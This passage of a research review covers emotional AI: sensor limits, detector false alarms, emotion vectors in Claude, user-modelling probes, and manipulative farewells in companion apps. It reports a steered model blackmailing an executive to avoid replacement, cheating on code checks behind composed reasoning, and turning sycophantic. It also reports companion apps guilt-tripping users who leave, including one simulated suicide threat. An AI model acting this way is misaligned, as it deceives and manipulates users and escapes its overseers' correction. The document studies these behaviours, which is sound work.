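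The miscarriage had the largest effect on how unpleasant the volunteers felt, but Argasiński found no reliable change in their skin conductance or heart activity. Skin conductance rose clearly for the explosion and somewhat less for a panicking victim and an aggressive bystander. Heart rate changed reliably only for the explosion and a scream. Argasiński thinks the volunteers' bodies reacted much more to how sudden and intense an event was than to its meaning. The volunteers' own ratings of how activated they felt did not change for any event.

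The sensor results also depended on the comparison. Five of the six events seemed to raise skin conductance relative to sitting at rest, but only three did relative to similar activity during the exercise. A watch that used its wearer's resting state as the baseline could easily mistake ordinary effort for emotion.

Argasiński concludes that machines can express emotion better than they can perceive it. The software could upset the volunteers without understanding them, because people had written the events in advance and the volunteers interpreted them. A system can read an emotional reaction only if the feeling shows up in what its sensors measure, so better sensors will not help much if they measure signals that don't reflect it. A system can therefore strongly affect a user's emotions without being able to tell what the effect was.

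The study supports this conclusion only for bodily signals. Argasiński did not test whether a camera, a microphone or a written conversation would have revealed more, or try to train a program to recognise the emotions from the sensor data. With 20 young adults, the study could also have missed small or brief reactions. *Emotion recognition in cross-linguistic legal context*, an exploratory study, provides some contrary evidence. Its model used skin conductance and heart-rate variability to predict emotion labels with 77.3% accuracy, but observers assigned those labels, so the result does not show that the model could identify what the speakers felt.

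### When most alarms are false

As with the office worker's scowls, even a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 express real distress. Its detector has a sensitivity, or recall, of 80%, so it flags 80% of the distressed messages. Its specificity is 90%, so it leaves 90% of the other messages unflagged.

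| | Real distress | No distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 1,140 messages, 160 of them correctly, for a precision of 14%. Its overall accuracy is 89.8%, lower than the 98% that a detector would score if it never flagged anything.

Higher sensitivity would barely change precision. At 95% sensitivity, the detector would correctly flag 190 of the 1,170 messages it flagged, or 16%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would help much more, cutting false alarms from 980 to 98 and raising precision to 62%.

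False alarms also add up for each user. Suppose someone who is not in distress sends 50 messages, and each has an independent 10% chance of setting off the detector. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. In practice the errors would not be independent and would probably cluster around certain users, such as people who often joke about dying of boredom.

Lv and colleagues' results suggest that some language models would raise many false alarms. On the part of their test that involved judging the severity of a psychological crisis, the best English score was 72%, and most models tended to overestimate the severity when the signals conflicted. Several, for example, rated a user as being at raised risk when the user complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday.

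### How accurate a system needs to be

A precision of 14% may be good enough for a crisis referral, depending on what the referral involves. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is in danger, B the benefit of acting if she is, and C the harm of acting if she is not. Acting does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose the chatbot asks the user whether she is safe and offers a helpline number. If this helps someone in danger 20 times as much as it annoys someone who is not, p only has to exceed 1/21, or about 5%. Sending the police to her home requires much better evidence. If an unnecessary visit does half as much harm as a necessary visit does good, p has to exceed 33%, and the detector's 14% is far too low. A company could use the detector to decide when to ask the question, and have a trained person read the conversation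 before anyone takes a more drastic step.

The rule covers only the messages that the detector flags. For a crisis referral, the 40 distressed messages that the detector missed may be the more serious problem, so the company also needs a detector with high sensitivity. It should not treat a user as safe just because the detector did not flag her messages.

Adjusting a chatbot's tone requires much less accuracy, because a user whose mood is missed usually just gets an ordinary reply. In Hong and colleagues' delivery task, a robot apologised for its mistakes, and in one condition Gemini adapted the apology to the emotion it had inferred. Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred the adapted apology. Gemini's descriptions matched the self-reports of these 31 only slightly better than those of the other nine, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants may have preferred the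 adapted apology simply because the robot seemed to be making an effort.

Mistakes in tone can still annoy people. One participant found the repeated apology "very disrespectful", and the adapted version did not restore the trust the robot lost by failing. Precision matters more than recall for adjusting tone, so a system should keep its normal tone unless it has fairly good evidence of a mood, and make only small changes that the user can easily correct.

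Hiring requires the most accuracy and a different kind of evidence. An applicant can lose a job because of an error and may never learn about it. Even human observers learn only a limited amount from a short interview. *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews* compared observers' ratings of 55 people in job-style interviews with the people's own descriptions of their personalities. The two matched best for extraversion, with a correlation of 0.41. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, someone who rates herself as more extraverted than average has only about a 63% chance of being rated that way by the observers.

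That study measured lasting traits, and an applicant's mood during one interview probably predicts job performance even less well. Before using an emotion score to reject anyone, an employer would need evidence that the score predicts performance and adds information that a work sample or an ordinary interview doesn't provide. High agreement with observers would not be that evidence, because the software might only be reproducing the impression applicants make on strangers.

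## What users can learn about the machine

A blush is evidence of embarrassment partly because people can hardly produce one on purpose and often wish they could hide it. A voice assistant's warmth, by contrast, is trained output. When the woman who lost her project hears "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful", she gets no involuntary sign that would let her check the words against an inner state.

### Where the warmth comes from

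*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains how a companion app comes to sound caring. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing, which includes plenty of apologies and condolences. Developers then ask people to compare replies, train a second model to predict which reply people will prefer, and adjust the first model towards replies that the second scores highly. People like agreement, so this favours agreeable replies. The paper cites work by Sharma and colleagues on five assistants, in which human raters sometimes preferred a well-written reply that confirmed a user's belief over an accurate one.

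Users feel understood in large part because the app names their emotions, restates what they said, tells them their reactions make sense, recalls earlier details and matches their way of talking. A company can switch off all of these behaviors with a text file of instructions, and the same network would then answer a user's bad news with a terse list of next steps. Similarly, training has made "I'm sorry" a likely reply to a complaint, so the apology alone does not show that anything in the system resembles regret.

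Fabes and colleagues argue that there is nobody behind the warm replies whose feelings the user could read. The network computes each reply afresh from the text it receives, and nothing waits for the user or misses her between messages. If a companion app sends a good-morning message, separate scheduling software has prompted the model to write it. A long relationship changes the user's brain, but it normally doesn't change the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text. The app stores what it "remembers" about her in files that someone can edit or delete.

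This is a good reason not to conclude that an app cares about a user because it remembers her father's name, but a weaker reason to conclude that nothing like an emotion occurs while the network computes a reply. People with severe amnesia keep no lasting memory of a conversation, but they still have feelings during it. Fabes and colleagues also build on a framework that assumes AI companions have no felt emotions, so their account of the machinery is not independent evidence for that assumption.

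### Emotion concepts inside Claude

A second position is that models have internal states that shape their behaviour, whether or not they feel anything. The most detailed evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic, the company that made the model.

They began with 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word or a close synonym. The team fed the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer of the network. They then calculated a vector, or direction in that activity, for each emotion:

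vector for "desperate" = average activity on the "desperate" stories − average activity across all the emotions

They also removed patterns common in unemotional conversations. They could then measure, for any new text, how far the model's activity pointed in the "desperate" direction.

The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user wrote that she felt great, that her pain had gone and that she had taken Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the rest of the message was identical. The model's activity therefore reflected the danger she was in, even though her message was cheerful.

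To find out whether the vectors affected behaviour, the team altered them, a technique called steering:

new activity = old activity + strength × vector

In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that discovers that its company plans to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished one was too likely to recognise the scenario as a test. Without steering, this version blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05, or one-twentieth of the typical size of the model's activity, raised this to 72%. Adding "calm" at the same strength reduced it to zero.

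In another test, the model had to write code that could not honestly pass all the checks. It cheated about 5% of the time when the team strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. Suppressing "calm" produced visible signs in the model's writing, including outbursts in capital letters. But when the team increased "desperate", the model could cheat while its reasoning read as composed and methodical, so a user might see no such signs.

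Steering also affected how the model treated users. One test message came from someone who believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Normally the model politely suggested that these were coincidences, but with the "loving" vector increased, it called the paintings "a profound gift". More generally, increasing "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with users when it should not), and suppressing them made it harsher.

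So an internal pattern lies behind Claude's warm tone, and it changes what the model does. But the pattern carries little information about any particular user. In eight test conversations, the "loving" vector became more active just before the model replied, whether the user had lost a job, complained about a useless answer or mentioned a boring report.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that the patterns do not imply any subjective experience. They leave open whether a model could have such experience. They also list differences from human emotion, including that a model has no heart rate or hormones and uses the same vectors for its own character, the user and people in stories. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading something cheerful.

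The steering results are good evidence that the patterns influence behaviour, because the researchers changed only the patterns and the behaviour changed too. They are less informative about how much the patterns matter in ordinary use, when nobody is amplifying them. They also concern only one company's model. *The Pain Axis* (2026) tested 25 models, and all responded similarly when researchers added a "pain" direction to their activity. Adding more of it produced statements such as "I'm trapped in the drawer", while subtracting it produced a mixture of relaxed and worried statements. However, adding almost any direction makes a model use related words, so a distressed sentence is weaker evidence than a change in how often a model cheats.

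The two positions are closer than they seem. Fabes and colleagues deny that there is a lasting subject who cares about the user, and Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find one. The remaining dispute is over how to interpret the model's activity during a single reply, and no experiment has yet shown whether that activity involves feeling.

### Asking the machine how it feels

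The most obvious way for a user to learn about a model's state is to ask it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this on eight models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They trained probes, simple formulas that each estimate one quantity from a network's activity. One probe measured how happy or sad the model's state was, and others measured interest, focus and impulsivity. Over 100 conversations with each model, they asked it to rate the same states from 0 to 9 and compared its answers with the probe readings.

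The ratings were a very poor guide to the state before the question. Even where the two were clearly related, the probe reading from before the question accounted for only 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average, compared with 13.6% when Martorell and Bianchi took the reading after the question. Asking for a rating also shifted the probe reading by about three standard deviations, and so did an unemotional question about how long the last reply had been. During the conversations, the happiness ratings tended to rise while the probe's happiness readings fell.

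These models were much smaller than leading commercial ones, and a number from 0 to 9 is a crude answer. Larger models might do better, although ratings from the largest model tested, with 27 billion parameters, were no more reliable than those from the smallest, with 1 billion. Until someone shows otherwise, a user has little reason to treat a model's "I'm feeling good today" as a measurement.

Some chatbots display their "thinking" before they reply, but a company can design that display too. In the *Watching AI Think* (2026) experiment, people discussed their own problems with a chatbot that showed its thinking for five seconds before each reply. The researchers had it show some participants thoughts about emotional support and others thoughts about expertise. Reasoning that nobody has staged can also mislead a reader, as Claude's composed reasoning did when the model cheated.

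Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, warns against taking a model's emotional language at face value. It also warns developers against training models to suppress such language, because the underlying patterns might remain and the model might learn to conceal them. That concealment would leave users knowing even less about the model.

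### What the system has concluded about the user

A chatbot also forms an internal representation of its user, and researchers have shown users part of it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines the internal activity of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, for signs of the user's age, gender, education and social class.

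They needed conversations with users whose characteristics they knew, so they had language models play the users. This produced 13,900 conversations. After the last message in each one, they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the network's activity at that point. Each probe then learned a set of weights:

p = σ(w · x)

Here x is a list of 5,120 numbers that describe the activity, w is the weight given to each, and σ converts the total into a probability. One probe might give the probability that the user went to college.

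The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on artificial conversations held back for testing. The unfinished sentence may have prompted the model to make an inference it would not otherwise have made. But a second set of probes, which used the model's activity at the end of the user's message, was right 91% to 96% of the time, so most of the information was present without the unfinished sentence.

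The chatbot's representation of the user affected its answers. When Chen and colleagues altered its internal activity to represent a poorer user, the chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and claimed there were none.

Next, 19 people used a version of the chatbot with a dashboard that showed its estimates and let users change them. After six messages, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not ask participants about their social class, so they could not check that estimate. Accuracy was lower than in the artificial conversations, probably because real people are more varied than users played by a language model. Over the whole conversation, the estimates were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

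Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had such a model of them, or that the model was so accurate. Five were uncomfortable seeing it, and seven worried about privacy. Most still wanted the dashboard, and one said she would rather see and adjust the estimates than have them invisible. Some used the controls to find bias. A man planning ten days in the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary after he set his social class to "low", and a woman got better answers when she told the system she was male.

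Wrong estimates were useful too. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed him that the chatbot had classified him as female. Without the dashboard, he could only have guessed why. The participants were mostly students and researchers, so other users might react differently or find the display harder to interpret.

Later research has found emotional information in the same kind of internal activity that the dashboard drew on, though the dashboard itself did not show mood. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to locate where models process the emotions in a text. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models group users' emotions into hierarchies, and that their biases in recognising emotions resemble people's. According to Sofroniew and colleagues,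 Claude has one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for those of the other participant in the conversation.

A model's estimate of mood may also affect how much information it gives the user. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) took 472 Reddit posts by people seeking support and fed them to two open models piece by piece, to simulate a user gradually opening up. At each step, a probe classed the model's estimate of the user's distress as none, mild, or moderate and above. As estimated distress rose, both models did less teaching (giving facts, skills or explanations). Reassurance seemed to increase, but less consistently.

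If the woman asked about her rights at work, such a model might explain less because it had classed her as distressed, though she might have preferred the explanation. The study does not prove that estimated distress causes models to explain less. Another language model supplied the distress labels used to train the probe, so the probe may detect distress in the text that the chatbot never acts on. Star and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate probe does not show that a model uses the information.

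### What the warmth is for

Even a perfect dashboard of moods and estimates would not show a user why the company wanted them. Companies publish some information about this. Anthropic's researchers compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active.

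In one test message, a user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened. The earlier version of the model expressed concern but said it hoped to help "while maintaining our special connection". The finished version called the isolation a warning sign.

Some disclosures come only after something has gone wrong. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission in 2025 that an updated GPT-4o had begun "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI said this was unintended, and it withdrew an update after many users complained of flattery. A company may not know what its training has encouraged until people are using the product.

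A general description of preference training leaves out most of what users need to judge the purpose of a reply. People may prefer a reply because it helps them or because it flatters them, and a high score could reflect either. Users would have to know what the company asked its raters to reward, and whether it counts longer conversations or more frequent visits as success when it chooses between versions of a model. They would also want to know whether estimates of their mood affect that choice.

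Users sometimes become suspicious. Cao and colleagues interviewed one person who felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then responded to his irritation instead of the problem. He may have been right about the effect, though the chatbot may simply have learned in training to sympathise with annoyed people.

### What users believe

In 2025, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American chatbot users who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. Almost all of them (75% to 99%, as the researchers use the term) described this empathy as a programmed imitation. The researchers divided empathy into understanding, sharing a feeling, caring, expressing support and helping. Most participants thought that chatbots could not share feelings or care, but they still valued the other three.

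This did not make them more guarded. Almost all said they told a chatbot more when it seemed empathetic, and some had discussed grief or trauma. One woman talked to a chatbot about her father's death and felt understood when it referred to things she had told it earlier. Most took no steps to protect their privacy. A few expected an empathetic chatbot to come with better data protection, although a sympathetic manner is no evidence of that.

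Knowing that the empathy was artificial made it easier for some people to open up. One man said he would feel less embarrassed telling ChatGPT something personal because it was a computer program. But a woman said she would be less willing to discuss her trauma if a chatbot seemed fake. Another participant explained how he could enjoy the comfort without believing in it: "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing".

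A notice saying that a chatbot has no feelings would therefore tell most of these people something they already believed, and might make some of them disclose more. Disclosing more also widens the emotional asymmetry, because the system learns more about the user while she learns nothing more about it. The study cannot show how common any of this is, because all 21 participants had used chatbots for therapy or companionship and were describing their own past behaviour. They may also have told chatbots more because they were upset, and being upset would itself have made an empathetic reply more likely.

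Fabes and colleagues worry about a different mistake. A user may correctly notice that a companion has adapted to her, and then conclude that their relationship has changed the companion in the same way it has changed her. As a test, they suggest that she open a second conversation with a companion that has the same name, personality and underlying model but none of the shared history. They predict that it would feel like a different companion, although only the stored text differs. They have not run this experiment, and they say researchers still need to find out whether users can tell the two kinds of change apart.

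The interviews by Cao and colleagues do not refute Fabes and colleagues. Most of the people interviewed used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, whereas Fabes and colleagues are concerned with apps built for a continuing relationship. Someone can also tell an interviewer that a chatbot feels nothing and still respond to it as if it did.

### Who can read the machine

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can partly read it, but ordinary users mostly cannot. Access depends on the company. Anthropic's staff could study Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic runs it, while Chen, Star and Martorell and their colleagues used models that anyone can download. A user of a commercial voice assistant receives sound and perhaps a transcript, neither of which includes the internal activity that a probe reads.

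Full access does not guarantee a correct reading either. When Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state, they trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, including hidden ones. It correctly identified 76% of the hidden emotions, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The team did not trust the classifier, which had probably learned quirks of the dialogues they had written for it.

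In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tried to give ordinary people some of the access to a model that researchers have. Participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot, and some of them saw a circular chart of how strongly the model's internal activity pointed towards traits such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity. Participants' expectations differed from the internal scores on 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyse. The scores are predictions from a small model's activity, so some of these differences may be errors in the scores. Participants who saw the chart trusted their chatbots more than those who did not, but they did not revise their instructions differently, and it is unclear whether the extra trust was justified.

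## Whether companion apps turn the asymmetry against their users

A companion app is a chatbot designed for a continuing friendly, romantic or supportive relationship. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing growth from 16 active apps in 2022 to 337 in July 2025. Users may tell these apps things they keep from other people, and the companies that make them usually earn more if users stay. A company could use what it learns about a lonely user to comfort her or to stop her from leaving.

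### How the apps hold attention

Rauh and colleagues examined five widely used apps: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. One researcher followed a script through sign-up, free use, a paid subscription and its cancellation. The team then searched recordings of these sessions for dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the company by steering users into choices against their own interests. All five apps contained many dark patterns. Misleading, hidden or delayed information accounted for 87 instances.

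A companion app's influence over its users begins with the persona. When people sign up for Replika, they answer a long survey about their desires and mental health, then design a companion that appears as an animated figure in its own room. The company hardly needs to infer a user's emotions at this stage, because if she answers that she is lonely, that is better evidence of what she feels than a camera could provide.

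Memory then makes the companion seem to share a life with her. Replika keeps a "diary", which suggests that the character is active while the app is closed. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes another app, Nika AI, which writes a journal entry about the companion's "feelings" after a conversation of more than fifty exchanges. An app can also use its reading of her emotions to choose what to store. A companion that asks about her father's operation a week later will seem more caring than one that asks about the weather.

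Mirroring depends most directly on reading emotion. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 screenshots of companion chats that people had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. Software transcribed the messages and scored each one for emotions such as joy, sadness, anger and love. The chatbots' emotional language closely followed the users'. People tend to post their most striking conversations, and the typical screenshot had only five turns, so the collection does not show what ordinary companion use is like. The scores also describe only the wording of the messages, not what anyone felt.

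In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), simulated users talked to Replika, and curiosity was the most common emotion in its replies, followed by caring. The paper interprets the curiosity as a way to draw users out and keep them talking, which may be right, though good friends also ask questions.

Some apps also send unsolicited messages. Linky users receive them from AI characters and from accounts that appear to be human. An app needs only a timer to send "Are you mad at me?" at nine in the evening, but a company that has estimated a user's mood could use that estimate to choose the hour and the wording.

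Companion apps try to make money from their users at many points. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement whenever a user opens a chat and suggests similar characters when she closes one. Linky has daily tasks and slot-machine games, and Nomi requires a subscription to create more than one companion. Several apps offer erotic content. A company that knew when a user felt rejected could offer her a more intimate paid feature that evening. Outside auditors cannot tell whether any of these companies does this.

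Advertising and subscriptions reward slightly different things. An app that sells advertisements earns more from each extra minute. A subscriber who chats for longer costs the company more in computing, so what matters most is that she doesn't cancel. If the cancellation rate is steady, her expected value is roughly:

value of a subscriber = monthly profit / share of subscribers who cancel each month

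If a companion app makes a profit of $8 a month on each subscriber and 10% of subscribers cancel each month, a subscriber is worth $80 to the company. Reducing cancellations to 8% raises that to $100. A user who keeps her subscription because she would feel guilty about abandoning her companion is therefore valuable even if she seldom talks to it. A user who stays because the app helps her is also valuable, and the company could not tell the two apart from its accounts.

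Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, presented themselves as needing care and escalated the relationship unprompted. Some made unwanted sexual advances. One generated a suicide threat when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online communities and public posts, so their study shows that these things happen but not how often.

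### What the apps say at goodbye

The best measurements concern the moment when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, and more than half of the longest did.

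De Freitas and colleagues then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 farewells from each. GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract calls the farewells "real". It exchanged four pairs of casual messages with a companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people independently classified each reply, and the analysis included only the replies on which they agreed.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none, and including it would lower the average to 31.2%. An earlier version of the paper gave 43%, a figure that still circulates. The later version says "nearly half" in its closing discussion, but 37.4% is the figure to use because its counts for the five apps add up to 374 of 1,000.

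Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them, but one app is too few to show that the business model is the reason.

The replies fell into six types. De Freitas and colleagues tested five of them in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Participants talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, then said goodbye as instructed. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines from the audit. Participants could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

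| Tactic | Wording tested | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after goodbye | Seconds spent after goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply | A plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
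| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – | – |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five lines kept people talking longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, comes from the fear-of-missing-out line, which raised the average from 0.23 messages to 3.60. That is about three extra messages and 82 extra seconds. Some of the increase is almost automatic, since anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to reply, wait for the answer and say goodbye again.

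The researchers told participants to say goodbye, so most of them probably had less reason to hurry than someone who needed to be elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that a single line can delay someone's exit, but it does not show that people return more often or spend more over the following months.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they felt when they read Jessie's last message and tested whether those feelings explained why they kept talking. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages and words, but not why they spent more time, which is consistent with quick, irritated replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra conversation.

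These explanations are less certain than the main result, because participants rated their feelings after they finished talking. Curiosity also seems to account for only a small part of the effect. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it accounted for about six or seven seconds of the extra time the fear-of-missing-out line produced. The same line had added 82 seconds in the first experiment.

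Politeness may account for some of the rest. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative line. About three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% used polite language to soften their exit. When Jessie pleaded not to be left alone, one participant offered reassurance: "You have been more than enough." Others pushed back, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

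Some tactics risked more backlash against the company than others. In the ratings experiment, participants rated every manipulative line as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Restraint and emotional neglect also made them much more inclined to quit the app, warn other people about it and think that the company deserved to be sued. The fear-of-missing-out line did not significantly change any of these, although it had held people longest. A company that tested farewells on its own users would therefore probably drop restraint and emotional neglect and keep the fear-of-missing-out line. However, these participants were judging a fictional company after reading a single exchange, and people who met the same line every night might come to resent it.

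### Recognising a goodbye is enough

None of these tactics requires the app to know how the user feels. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in old conversations by searching for exact matches to a list of 60 expressions, including "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". A manual check confirmed that this worked well. A programmer could have written such a detector decades ago, and an app could use one to trigger a "before you go" message without a microphone, a camera or an estimate of the user's mood.

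Machines can exploit emotions even if they read them badly, because they can rely on feelings that most people share, such as curiosity about an unfinished sentence or reluctance to be rude. Sceptics' evidence that machines read emotions badly therefore doesn't rule out exploitation, a point that the debate about emotional AI often overlooks. Similarly, the software in Argasiński's rescue exercise reliably caused distress without detecting it.

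In the experiment with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out message worked equally well on those who had talked to the companion for 5 minutes before saying goodbye and those who had talked for 15. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that a relationship of many months might still make guilt more effective.

It is also unclear whether anyone designed these replies. A company might have instructed its model to delay users who try to leave, or the model might have learned from romantic fiction that lovers protest when someone leaves. "\*Grabs you by the arm\*" reads like role-play, and several of the apps let users write their own characters. If manipulation has to be intentional, as Susser and colleagues hold, the audit cannot establish it. On Klenk's account, a company that left such replies in place without caring how they affected users would still be manipulating those users. The company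 also becomes more responsible once it has seen the figures.

### A month with a chatbot

Making someone lonelier or more dependent matters much more than delaying a goodbye by a minute, but these effects take weeks to study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or anything the person liked).

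In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the engaging voice was instructed to express feelings openly and "reflect the user's emotions when it feels right", while the neutral voice was instructed to keep the same tone whatever the user's emotional state.

Over the month, people averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that both voice groups were slightly less lonely than the text group and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The engaging voice group was the least dependent. The differences in loneliness were tiny, with coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent.

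Adjusting for time spent talking weakens even these comparisons, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. People who spent the same amount of time with different chatbots can therefore differ in other ways. For example, someone who typed to a chatbot for ten minutes a day may have been more troubled than someone who spent ten minutes a day chatting to one with a lively voice.

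The trial's best-known result is only a correlation. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for everyone's starting scores, but they did not assign anyone to heavy use. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup. The links with trust in the chatbot, attachment style and earlier use of companion apps are correlations too.

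Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial provides little information about people who spend every evening with one.

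### Relief from loneliness

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found clearer benefits in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, people rated their loneliness before and after talking to a companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person, and more than the videos. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises these experiments, notes that the person was a stranger and that the companion also reduced loneliness more than journaling or a task-based assistant.

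A second experiment found that a companion kept reducing loneliness over a week. A third found that the benefit depended partly on how well the chatbot held a conversation, but more on whether people felt heard. People also underestimated how much a companion would help. De Freitas has produced some of the best evidence both for and against companion apps.

The two sets of results are compatible. De Freitas and colleagues mainly measured how loneliness changed from before a conversation to after it, while Fang and colleagues measured loneliness after a month. A conversation could make someone feel less lonely that evening without changing how lonely they are by the end of the month.

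Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) observed both in a larger trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made an open model more or less "relationship-seeking" through steering, the same kind of technique that Sofroniew and colleagues applied to Claude. The most relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the user, while the least were formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional or political topics, and to use a model with or without access to their earlier chats.

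People felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale after talking to the warmer versions, but this advantage shrank over the month. People also came to find the warm versions less engaging, and their lead over the cold ones on this measure fell from 11 points to 4. At the end of the month, there was no detectable difference in emotional health or in social health, which included loneliness.

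Attachment moved in the other direction. Users of the warmer versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. They classed 23% of all participants as showing this pattern and estimated that warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 people, compared with cold ones. The 23% means little by itself, since random variation in the ratings would put some people in that group. The difference between the groups is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to the versions.

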